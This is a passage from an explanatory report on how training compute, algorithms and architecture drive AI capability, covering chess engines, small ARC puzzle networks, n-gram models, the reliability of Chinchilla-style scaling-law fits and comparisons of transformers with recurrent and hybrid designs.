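Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research develops that possibility in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects early versions of any new approach to be inefficient, so they would first become useful on very large clusters. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use far more compute to train a system that automates much of AI research. Developers could also combine the new approach with language models. In that case, the companies with the most chips would keep their advantage for a while, even if the final algorithm needed very few chips.

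Byrnes compares his expected system to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games from scratch and quickly passed human level. To quantify that speed, Greenblatt estimates that tenfold more compute improved the play of the closely related AlphaGo Zero by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human Go players. Going from a skilled player to well beyond the best human is about 5.5 standard deviations, so it would take roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. A developer with a large cluster could easily supply that much, unlike a hobbyist with one card.

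### Chess engines

Nobody has built the brain-like system, so all these figures are estimates. Chess, which has been measured for decades, shows how little compute a narrow skill can need. Byrnes notes that an AlphaZero-style network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play at a superhuman level, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses.

Traditional chess engines involve no training. The programmer writes a formula that scores a position, for example by counting pieces, and the engine searches through millions of continuations for the move that leads to the best score. The engine uses its compute during the game. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second on specially built chips.

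Later chess software needed far less compute to play at Deep Blue's level. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, ran the engine Stockfish at reduced speeds and estimated that it would have reached that level on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. He estimated that better software had cut the compute needed by a factor of about a hundred, equivalent to ten years of hardware progress. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, studied chess along with fields such as factoring and scheduling, and found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware.

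Stockfish added a neural network in 2020. The network is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and it replaced the hand-written score while leaving the search in place. This raised the engine's strength by about 90 points on the Elo scale, on which a player's expected score against an opponent rated d points lower is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 90, that gives 63%. If doubling an engine's speed adds 60 points, the network helped as much as one and a half doublings, or 2.8 times the compute. A doubling adds less than that at the top level, so the real saving was probably larger.

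*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) reported that AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, and still won their match easily. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips for nine hours to generate AlphaZero's practice games. The new design cut the number of positions searched per move a thousandfold but increased training compute, because it required a large training run that Stockfish did not need.

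### Compute in other fields

Progress with methods other than neural networks also seems to have depended heavily on compute. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) studied five fields that long relied on such methods: chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It found that computing power accounted for half or more of the improvement in each field.

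Each extra unit of compute had a tiny effect, but compute mattered because it grew so fast, by between 38% and 145% a year since 1990, depending on the field. At the lower rate it grows 25-fold in a decade, and at the higher rate almost 8,000-fold. Steady progress in these fields therefore relied on exponential growth in compute, much as it does with language models. Thompson and colleagues count the algorithm changes needed to use bigger machines as part of compute's share, so the figure of half or more may overstate hardware's contribution.

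In weather prediction, a neural network can produce forecasts with less compute than traditional systems, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip and beat the leading traditional system on about 90% of the measures tested. It still depended on the older method for its training data, decades of past weather records that physical simulations had helped to reconstruct.

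### Tables of data

Neural networks have had more trouble with tables, such as a bank's records of its customers. The usual alternative is gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts the rows using a series of yes-or-no questions, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Training often takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets, most of them with around 10,000 training examples. The tree-based models did better, even without counting their greater speed. The networks had difficulty ignoring irrelevant columns and learning functions that change abruptly.

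The gap has since narrowed. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 51 datasets with a leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. In its first results, boosted trees were still strong, but neural networks caught up when researchers gave them more computing time and averaged the predictions of several versions. On small datasets, networks pretrained on large numbers of other tables did best. Trees still need less compute for many practical jobs, but they no longer always win when data are scarce, because a pretrained network can use what it learned from other tables.

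### Small networks on ARC puzzles

The best-known recent challenge to large models comes from the ARC puzzles, which François Chollet designed in 2019 to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The program that won a 2020 contest tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. It used no neural network and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, at a time when language models could solve almost none.

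In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a neural network with only 27 million parameters. Its design, loosely inspired by the brain, has one part that updates slowly and another that updates quickly. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 puzzles, which they expanded by rotating the grids and swapping colours, with no pretraining on text. They reported that it scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, the original set, ahead of several much larger models.

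ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles and measured 32%. It then removed or replaced parts of the system to see what mattered. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points, so the brain-inspired structure contributed little. Much more came from a loop in which the network repeatedly feeds its answer back in and improves it. The first round of refinement added 13 points. HRM also trains on the example pairs of the puzzles it will be tested on. When ARC Prize trained it on those pairs alone, it still scored 31% on the public test, compared with 41% with the full training set. Most of its skill was therefore specific to those puzzles, and solving a new one would require training it again.

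*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) kept the loop and removed most of the rest. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters in two layers. The network holds a draft answer and a set of working notes. It revises the notes six times, then uses them to revise the answer. A round repeats this cycle three times and then checks the result. Each pass uses the same two layers, so one round has the depth of a 42-layer network, and the model can take up to 16 rounds.

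| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM (2025) | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| TRM (2025) | 7 million | 40% | 6% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, high effort (2025) | Undisclosed | 35% | 3% |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | Undisclosed | 67% | 16% |

These are ARC Prize's results on hidden puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau reported 45% and 8% for TRM on the public set. Training took about three days on four H100s. Even at 40% utilisation, which is probably too high for such a small network, that is only 4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/8,000 of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. This is impressively little compute for a model that scored higher than o3-mini.

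Large models have since far exceeded these scores. In November 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set. The small networks have shown no comparable way to improve. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled TRM to four layers, its accuracy on difficult Sudoku puzzles fell from 87% to about 80%. She attributed the drop to overfitting, meaning that the larger network memorised its few training examples. A design that gets worse with size can be an excellent choice for one task with little data, but developers can't make it more capable by using more compute to train a larger version.

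### General language ability

The main non-neural method for language is the n-gram model, which predicts the next word by looking up what followed the same few words in a collection of text. Building one takes counting and storage but very little arithmetic. Traditional versions look back only about four words, because most longer sequences never occur twice in a collection of ordinary size.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) removed this limit in *Infini-gram*. They indexed 5 trillion tokens, as much text as developers used to train large neural models at the time, and for each prediction they looked up the longest matching passage in the collection. The method guessed the next token correctly 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a traditional model that looks back four tokens. Combining its predictions with those of neural models also lowered the neural models' perplexity considerably.

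By itself, the method fails on new text. If a passage has appeared only once before, the model gives a probability of 1 to the token that followed it and 0 to every other token. The loss becomes infinite if any token with a probability of 0 appears, so Liu and colleagues could measure perplexity only by combining the method with a neural model. They also found that the lookups could make generated text worse by taking it off topic. A larger collection of text supplies longer matches, but the model still cannot answer a question by combining two passages that never appeared together.

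None of these alternatives has been shown to achieve greater general language ability than the transformer at the same levels of compute. The closest competitors on language, recurrent and state-space models, are also neural networks trained to predict text. The lack of a better result is weaker evidence against the alternatives than it may appear, because developers have spent billions of dollars on scaling transformers and very little on anything else.

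A brain-like system of the kind Byrnes expects might not show up on such a curve. He thinks it would learn by exploring and working things out, not by imitating human text, so it would not be trained to achieve a low loss on text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that its capabilities would not depend on training data the way those of language models do. He also expects it to go from unimpressive to better than people at nearly everything within two years. If he is right, a scaling ladder built from early versions would give little warning, and the low compute requirement could be measured only when the system was almost finished.

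## How far a fitted scaling law can be trusted

Forecasts for ordinary language models also depend on how well results from small models predict those of large ones, because nobody can afford to try every design at full size. All four views of what drives capability rely on some kind of extrapolation.

A power law describes only the middle part of the relation between resources and error. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), a model with very little data does no better than a best guess. With more data, its error falls as a power law and eventually levels off at the irreducible loss. A scaling exponent therefore describes the models researchers measured, within the range they measured.

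### Building a scaling ladder

A scaling ladder starts with a recipe for how a model's depth, width and training text grow with its compute budget. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) built a ladder of transformers with 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters in their study of optimisers, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*. Larger models had more attention heads, and the width and number of layers grew in proportion. They trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter.

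Each run also needs good settings. If the learning rate suits large models better than small ones, the small ones end up with needlessly high losses and the curve looks too steep. Ferbach and colleagues tried learning rates a factor of two apart at each size, then searched more finely around the best. This took too much compute for their largest models, so for those they used a rule fitted to the smaller ones. The losses used to fit a scaling law can therefore themselves depend on extrapolated learning rates. The whole project used the equivalent of about 22 years on a single H100.

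The mix of model sizes and amounts of text matters too. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, then D always equals 20N, and the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + A/N^a + B/(20N)^b

When a and b are nearly equal, the last two terms shrink at almost the same rate, and the runs determine little more than their sum. A fit could attribute nearly all the avoidable loss to small models, or nearly all of it to too little text, and match the data about equally well. A developer who wanted to train a small model on a lot of text would draw very different conclusions from those two fits. Separating the two effects requires a ladder of runs with different ratios of text to model size.

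### The three Chinchilla methods

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find how the best model size grows with compute. In one, they trained each model size for several different lengths of time and plotted loss against compute for all the runs. At any given amount of compute, the best of the tested sizes is the one whose run has the lowest loss. They needed the different lengths because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss further. A model halfway through a long run has not yet had that reduction, so it looks worse than a model whose training was planned to end at that point.

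The equal-compute method sets the compute budgets in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and spent each one on a range of model sizes, training the smaller models on more text. At each budget, loss falls and then rises as model size grows, so they fitted a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size and took its minimum as the best size. The true curve isn't a parabola, and *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) cites work by Czech and colleagues showing that the parabola can give biased estimates when the tested sizes are spread widely or centred away from the minimum.

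The parametric method fits the whole formula, with its five constants, to all the runs at once. It is the most useful method for forecasting because it predicts the loss as well as the best model size, but it is also the one that went wrong. It gave an exponent of 0.46 for the growth of the best model size with compute, while the lowest points gave 0.50 and the equal-compute curves gave 0.49.

### Fitting the formula

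The parametric fit compares the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. The difference between them, z, is the log residual, and for small errors it is close to the percentage error. Each run then receives a penalty called the Huber loss:

penalty = z²/2 if |z| is at most δ

penalty = δ(|z| − δ/2) if |z| is larger

δ is 0.001, so the upper line applies only to errors below about 0.1%. Suppose the formula gives a loss of 2.50 for a run that reached 2.55. Then z is −0.0198, and the penalty is 0.001 × (0.0198 − 0.0005), or about 0.000019. Doubling the error would roughly double this penalty, whereas it would quadruple a squared-error penalty. The slower growth keeps a single failed run from pulling the curve towards it. The fitting error is the average penalty over all runs.

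A computer then searches for the five constants that give the lowest fitting error. It starts from a guess and adjusts the constants until no small change reduces the error. There can be several such stopping points, some with higher error than others, so the result depends on where the search starts. Hoffmann and colleagues ran the search from 4,500 starting points, covering every combination of five values for E, six each for A and B, and five for each exponent, and kept the best result.

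The original Chinchilla fit failed at this step because the search stopped before reaching a minimum. The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required more than 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had probably used fewer than 500.

The error substantially changes the recommended model size and amount of training data. For Chinchilla's training compute of roughly 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the published constants give an optimum of 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to the real model's 70 billion and 1.4 trillion. Some of the difference comes from rounding the published exponents to two decimal places. The corrected constants also raise the growth exponent from 0.46 to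 0.51, in line with the other two methods, so the correction strengthens the original study's main conclusion.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Under the Kaplan law, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with a thousand times more compute should make the model about 155 times larger. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.50 gives a factor of only 32.

In 2024 Pearce and Song attributed much of this gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, and many of its models were small. In the series of models that Ferbach and colleagues built, the smallest has 46 million parameters, of which 7 million are outside the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back. The largest has 2.6 billion, of which 2.4 billion are outside those layers. From the smallest model to the largest,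 the full count grows 57-fold, while the count without those layers grows 333-fold. Leaving out the embeddings therefore makes the best model size appear to grow much faster with compute. The distortion fades in large models, where embeddings are a small share of the total.

Porian and colleagues, also in 2024, reproduced the Kaplan result and then removed its causes one at a time. They found three:

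- Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the computation in the network's last layer.
- Their warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero, was too long for small models.
- They had not adjusted the optimiser's settings to the size of the model.

A long warmup wastes much of a short run. At small budgets this favours smaller models trained on more text, so the best model size starts lower and seems to rise faster as compute grows. After correcting all three problems, Porian and colleagues closely matched the Chinchilla law. They also found that the learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed for the disagreement, was not essential to the match.

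*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduced the discrepancy in transformers with only two layers and a 100-token context by including or excluding embedding parameters from the count. The discrepancy thus came largely from how researchers counted parameters and tuned small runs.

### How much error the Chinchilla advice can survive

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the parameter counts of the 50 models listed in the Chinchilla paper from each model's dimensions. None matched the published figures. The differences averaged 7.4% and reached 15.2%.

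Three refits of the formula used the published model sizes, the recalculated sizes, and sizes from a modified calculation that matched most of the published figures. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio was steadier with the recalculated sizes, falling by about 0.6 instead of 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute.

Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the sizes on purpose. Multiplying every size by the same constant c does little harm, because

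A/N^a = (A × c^a)/(cN)^a

The error changes the fitted value of A but not the exponent. It also changes the recommended number of tokens per parameter, but that number is still the same for every compute budget.

Adding the same number of parameters to every model's count is worse. An extra 40 million nearly doubles the count for the smallest model but raises it by only 0.3% for the largest. The same fall in loss then happens over a narrower range of sizes, so the fitted exponent rises. Over the range of additions and subtractions tested, the exponent a went from 0.20 to 0.48. Leaving out embeddings is an error of roughly this kind. Schaeffer and colleagues note that including the output layer raised the exponent from 0.072 to 0.152 in Porian and colleagues' work, and including embeddings raised it from 0.135 to 0.366 in Pearce and Song's.

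They conclude that Chinchilla remains a durable guide. The evidence is convincing for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text, especially since moderate departures from the best balance raise the loss only slightly. Forecasts of loss are less reliable. The same additions and subtractions moved the estimated irreducible loss from 1.57 to 1.90, and the higher figure exceeds the total loss of 1.88 that the corrected constants predict for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

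### The assumed irreducible loss

Irreducible loss is hard to measure because training runs do not come close enough to it. Over the measured range, a curve that falls steeply toward a high minimum can be almost identical to one that falls gently toward a low minimum.

Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting L = E + K/C^f to one set of runs several times, where K and f are constants and C is compute. They changed only the highest irreducible loss that the fit could choose. The exponent f ranged from 0.048 to 0.074. They also fitted a formula with two power-law terms, one that falls steeply at first and one that falls slowly throughout. Their constants give these losses:

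| Compute (FLOP) | E = 0.013, f = 0.048 | E = 1.046, f = 0.074 | Two power-law terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^18 | 3.21 | 3.21 | 3.19 |
| 3.6 × 10^20 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.85 | 1.97 | 2.04 |
| 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 1.77 |

The largest run used less than 10^21 FLOP, so only the top two rows are within the measured range. The forecasts diverge in the rows below those. Reaching a loss of 1.70 would take about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP on the curve with the low minimum and about 17 times as much, 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, on the curve with the high minimum.

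Ferbach and colleagues blame the single power law, which merges a steep early phase and a slow later one into one exponent. Their two-term formula fits much more closely, but it also has two more constants, which would improve any fit. The search for the best fit may also be part of the problem. In every version, the fitted irreducible loss was well below the highest value allowed. A limit that the fit never reaches shouldn't affect the best answer, so the search probably stopped at different sets of constants that fit almost equally well.

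The exponent also depends on how researchers count compute. On the same runs, it was 0.065 without the embeddings, 0.074 with them, and 0.069 with attention counted instead.

Some studies leave out the irreducible loss, and Barkeshli and colleagues warn that this can make an exponent less than half as large as it should be. Ferbach and colleagues read the data for OpenAI's GPT-4 ladder off a published graph and got an exponent of 0.067 without an irreducible loss and 0.120 with one. The Kaplan exponent of 0.050 for compute is not comparable with the Chinchilla figure of about 0.15 because the Chinchilla figure applies only to the loss above the irreducible minimum.

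Barkeshli and colleagues also question the Chinchilla formula. They found that it often fits much worse than a small neural network trained to predict loss from model size and amount of data, and they recommend such methods for finding the best proportions of the two. These methods are sensible for predicting loss between existing runs, but far beyond those runs they are even less constrained than a formula.

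### Near-equal fits with different forecasts

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured this ambiguity in four ladders from the literature, two of which other researchers had reconstructed from published graphs.

| Ladder | Runs | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 1 × 10^22 |
| Apple's DCLM models | 149 | 1 × 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 |
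| Marin's Delphi | 81 | 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 |

For each ladder, they fitted the five constants by the standard procedure, with 3,125 starting points, and recorded the fitting error. They then looked for other sets of constants that fitted the runs at least as well, and picked the two that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the ladder's largest budget, assuming 20 tokens per parameter.

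The two extreme curves both matched the data as well as the standard fit did, but the compute needed to reach the same loss differed between them by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

These factors make the differences in loss seem larger than they are, because even a large increase in compute lowers the loss only slightly. The extremes also don't show how likely each curve is. But the search Mlodozeniec and Frei used isn't guaranteed to find the most extreme values, so the true ranges could be wider.

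Part of the ambiguity comes from a poor search for the best fit. The standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, and fewer alternatives match a better fit. More starting points usually narrowed the range, although on the Llama 3 ladder, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125.

Better searching doesn't remove the problem entirely. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten artificial data points between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, with 2% noise, from a curve whose slope changes partway. Two fits of a simple power law with an irreducible loss were both within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the fits differed 75-fold in the compute needed for a given loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the example to be ambiguous, so a 75-fold difference is not typical, but it proves that nearly perfect fits to the same data can give very different forecasts.

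### A search with a guarantee

An ordinary search cannot show how far its answer is from the best one. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a method that can. They start by rewriting each power-law term. For a single resource x, such as compute, the formula becomes

L = E + K × r^s

where K is the size of the term at the smallest x in the ladder, r is e raised to the power of minus the exponent, and s is the natural logarithm of x divided by that smallest value. Since s is never negative within the ladder, raising E, K or r can never lower a prediction.

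The search then works as follows:

1. Choose a range for each constant. Together the ranges form a box that contains every combination of values within them.
2. Calculate each run's loss from the lowest values in the box, then from the highest. Every other combination in the box gives a loss between the two.
3. Compare this interval with the observed loss. If the observation is outside it, the distance to the nearer end is an error that no combination in the box can avoid.
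4. Turn these unavoidable errors into penalties and average them over all the runs. The result is a lower bound on the fitting error anywhere in the box.
5. Discard the box if its lower bound is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise cut it in half and repeat.
6. Stop when the best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest lower bound that remains.

For example, suppose a box has E between 1.5 and 1.7, K between 1.0 and 1.2, and r between 0.7 and 0.8, and a run has s = 2. The lowest values give a loss of 1.5 + 1.0 × 0.7² = 1.99, and the highest give 1.7 + 1.2 × 0.8² = 2.47. If the run's actual loss was 2.60, every combination in the box gives a loss that is at least 0.13 too low, so the computer can rule out all of them after these two calculations.

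A variant of the method finds the range of forecasts. It keeps every box that might contain a nearly optimal fit and looks for the highest and lowest losses these boxes allow at the target budget. For a formula with three constants, finding each end of the range took less than a minute. For the Chinchilla formula, which has five, the method could certify the best fit, but certifying the range at a useful tolerance needed more computing power than Mlodozeniec and Frei had, so the factors of 14 to 146 come from an ordinary search.

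### From loss to benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate than loss because small models often score no better than chance. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), which describes one model in the Delphi ladder, puts the threshold for beating chance on its tests at about 10^21 FLOP. Below that, accuracy stays near chance even while the model assigns steadily higher probabilities to the right answers.

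Marin, a group that develops language models openly, forecasts a model's accuracy in two steps. It first fits a scaling law to a smooth measure, such as the probability of the right answer or the bits per byte of a worked solution. It then converts that measure into accuracy using an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. Other researchers fit accuracy directly to compute, but this only works if the small models already score above chance.

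The S-shaped curve can magnify errors. Suppose that accuracy on a test with four choices follows

accuracy = 25% + 75%/(1 + e^((L − 2.0)/0.05))

where L is the loss. At a loss of 2.3 the model scores 25%, no better than guessing, and at 2.0 it scores 62.5%. A forecaster who expects a loss of 2.0 but is wrong by 2% in either direction will see a score of anywhere from 48% to 77%. Near the top or bottom of the curve, the same error would hardly matter.

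Converting loss to accuracy also assumes that the relation between them is the same for the new model as for the models used to fit the curve. Different training text can change that relation, and so can post-training, as it did between GPT-4o and o3.

### Held-out runs and published ranges

The most convincing test of a scaling law is to publish a forecast for a large run before its result is known. Marin did this for Delphi, using runs of up to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to forecast the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 10^23 FLOP. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result. If loss falls at the rate in the corrected Chinchilla formula, an error of that size is equivalent to misjudging the compute by only about 11%.

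Delphi is also one of the four ladders in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found a range of at least 14-fold in compute at the same distance beyond the data. The two results are compatible because Marin's curve was right, but other curves that matched the small runs as well as the standard fit would have been wrong. One success cannot show whether Marin's methods reliably pick the right curve or Marin was partly lucky.

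More such forecasts would help answer that. Marin also registered a loss of 2.252 in advance for a mixture-of-experts run of 10^23 FLOP, and the model's loss came out lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). OpenAI has reported a longer extrapolation, in which it predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But it published the prediction together with the result, so outsiders cannot check how many other curves it considered.

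A single predicted loss is also hard to judge. A result below 2.252 could mean that the recipe worked unusually well at scale or that the forecast was not that precise. If forecasters published the range of losses predicted by all the fits that match the data about equally well, a result outside that range would count against the formula. The range should also allow for random variation between runs, since each point in the four ladders comes from one run with one random starting state. Marin has released several repeats of its large Delphi runs, which can be used to estimate this variation.

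Comparisons between designs need the same treatment, because an error in either curve changes the estimated gain. The estimated 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM depends on a far longer extrapolation than the 300-fold extrapolation in Marin's test. Training one LSTM with 10^22 FLOP would check much of it. That would cost about $16,000 at DeepSeek's rate of about $1.60 per 10^18 FLOP, but probably several times more in practice, because LSTMs use modern chips inefficiently.

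## Does the network architecture change the rate of improvement?

Leading language models are no longer built from LSTMs, but the same question applies to every design that might replace or improve the transformer. It is whether the new architecture shifts the loss curve by a constant factor or makes it steeper.

If a new design needs two thirds as much compute at every scale, a rival can match it by using 50% more compute with the old design. Frontier training compute grows by that much in about three months. The new design's advantage keeps growing with the compute budget only if its scaling curve is steeper, meaning that its performance improves faster as compute increases.

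### Why the data might set the slope

Most researchers have expected a change of architecture to multiply the compute needed by a constant factor and leave the rate of improvement the same. A theory of scaling laws proposed by Michaud and colleagues (2023) explains why. In this theory, text prediction consists of a huge number of separate tasks, a few common and most rare, and a model learns the common ones first. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to compare architectures.

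Suppose the share of tokens that depend on the k-th most common task is proportional to 1/k^(s+1), where s is a positive number that describes the text. After a model has learned the n most common tasks, the remaining ones account for a share proportional to 1/n^s. If each task takes m parameters, a model with N parameters can learn N/m tasks, so

avoidable loss = constant × (m/N)^s

Similarly, if learning a task takes t examples of it, D tokens contain enough examples of a number of tasks proportional to (D/t)^(1/(s+1)). Therefore

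avoidable loss = constant × (t/D)^(s/(s+1))

A better architecture may learn each task with fewer parameters or fewer examples, which lowers m or t. Both exponents depend only on s, so the slope stays the same.

Merrill and colleagues add that some tasks don't suit a given network, so it has to approximate them with something like a large lookup table. Suppose each of these tasks takes 10m parameters and each of the others takes m. An architecture that reduces the share of unsuitable tasks from 20% to 10% lowers the average from 2.8m to 1.9m parameters per task, so it needs about a third fewer parameters at every scale.

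The theory also predicts the exponent for text from the exponent for parameters, but real fits match this prediction only sometimes. In Merrill and colleagues' transformer runs, the exponent for parameters was 0.252, which implies 0.201 for text, close to the measured 0.213. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, the exponent for parameters is 0.348, which implies 0.258 for text, but the fitted value is 0.366.

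Barkeshli and colleagues cast doubt on the mechanism. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, and the loss followed power laws even though the data had no power-law pattern. When they trained transformers on progressively simpler imitations of web text, the exponent for parameters changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. The data clearly affect the exponent for parameters, but perhaps for a different reason than the theory gives. These experiments used only transformers, so they don't show whether the architecture matters too.

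### How recurrent layers save operations

The main rivals to attention are modern recurrent layers and their close relatives, state-space layers such as Mamba. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. A recurrent layer instead keeps a memory of fixed size. In its simplest form, which Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, use as their starting point, the layer computes three quantities from each token, k, v and q, and then

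new memory = old memory + k × v

output = q × memory

Here v is the content to store, k determines where in the memory it goes, and q determines what the layer reads out. Gated DeltaNet, a newer version, also lets old contents fade and clears a location before writing to it. Each token takes the same number of operations however long the text is, so the total number of operations grows in proportion to the text's length. Because these updates are linear, chips can process many tokens at once during training, which they cannot do with a classic LSTM.

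*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives exact formulas for the number of operations used by attention and by the recurrent layer in xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM. For a text of 8,192 tokens, an attention head of size 128 uses about 2.1 million operations per token, while a recurrent head of the same size uses about 84,000 per token regardless of the text's length.

The saving for a whole model is much smaller, because most operations in a transformer involve its parameters. A typical layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, and attention over T tokens adds a fraction of roughly T/(12d) to the operations those parameters require.

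| Text length (tokens) | Added by attention at width 1,024 | Added by attention at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 17% | 4% |
| 8,192 | 67% | 17% |
| 16,384 | 133% | 33% |

Recurrent layers therefore save more compute on longer texts. But at a fixed text length the saving shrinks as models get wider, so if it were the only advantage of recurrent networks, that advantage would decline with scale.

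However, a fixed-size memory cannot hold everything in a long text. Merrill and colleagues trained small networks on artificial programming exercises. The transformer could look up one entry in a long list almost perfectly but failed to follow a long series of changes to a variable. The recurrent network could follow the changes but failed at the lookup. A hybrid, which alternates recurrent and attention layers, could do both.

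### Comparisons with the transformer

In Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 comparison, extra parameters helped transformers more than LSTMs. In 2022, Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures and found that the best one could change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues later measured a widening gap between LSTMs and transformers, though only in very small models. These results suggest that architecture can affect the rate of improvement, but most of the evidence is that other designs scale worse than transformers.

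To find designs that scale better, Poli and colleagues first screened candidates on artificial tasks that take minutes to train on, such as recalling, copying and compressing short sequences. They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The best new designs had up to 20% lower perplexity than the best existing ones at the same compute, a difference of 0.22 in loss. Some of these designs combined attention and recurrence but also used mixture-of-experts, so the hybrid structure may not account for all of the 20%. A lower loss at equal compute also doesn't show whether the advantage grows as compute increases.

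Beck and colleagues covered a much wider range, training 292 transformers and 380 xLSTM models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Training compute ran from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In the runs they used to compare loss against compute, xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget.

But xLSTM's loss did not fall faster than the transformer's as compute increased. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the scaling exponent was 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. xLSTM's exponent was also slightly lower at four higher token-to-parameter ratios. If these exponents are exact, xLSTM's gain shrinks by 9% to 24% with every hundredfold increase in compute. However, the fits leave out the irreducible loss, and the differences between the two architectures' exponents are about as large as the variation in the transformer's own exponent,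 so a constant gain is also plausible.

The gain probably comes from operations that need less compute. For a given amount of compute, the best xLSTM model had more parameters than the best transformer, but xLSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters reached about the same loss. When Beck and colleagues lengthened the training texts from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best transformer size fell sharply, while the best xLSTM size hardly changed. The comparison may favor xLSTM somewhat, because the transformer was an older design with full attention in every layer and both networks used a training recipe developed for xLSTM.

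Merrill and colleagues, most of whom work at the Allen Institute for AI, built a hybrid in which three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet and the fourth uses attention. They compared it with their own transformer, Olmo 3, at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, training each size on five amounts of text. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable. When they fixed both exponents at 0.22, the constant for the data penalty was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. This difference is statistically clear and means the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much text as the hybrid to reach the same data penalty.

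The small runs are weak evidence about larger ones. At 10^22 FLOP, the projected loss is 0.042 lower for the hybrid, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. Merrill and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on about 5.5 trillion tokens, or 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. It matched the equivalent Olmo 3 model's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a gain of about 1.5-fold, and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. The two models differed in a few other settings, but architecture studies rarely include such a close comparison at this scale.

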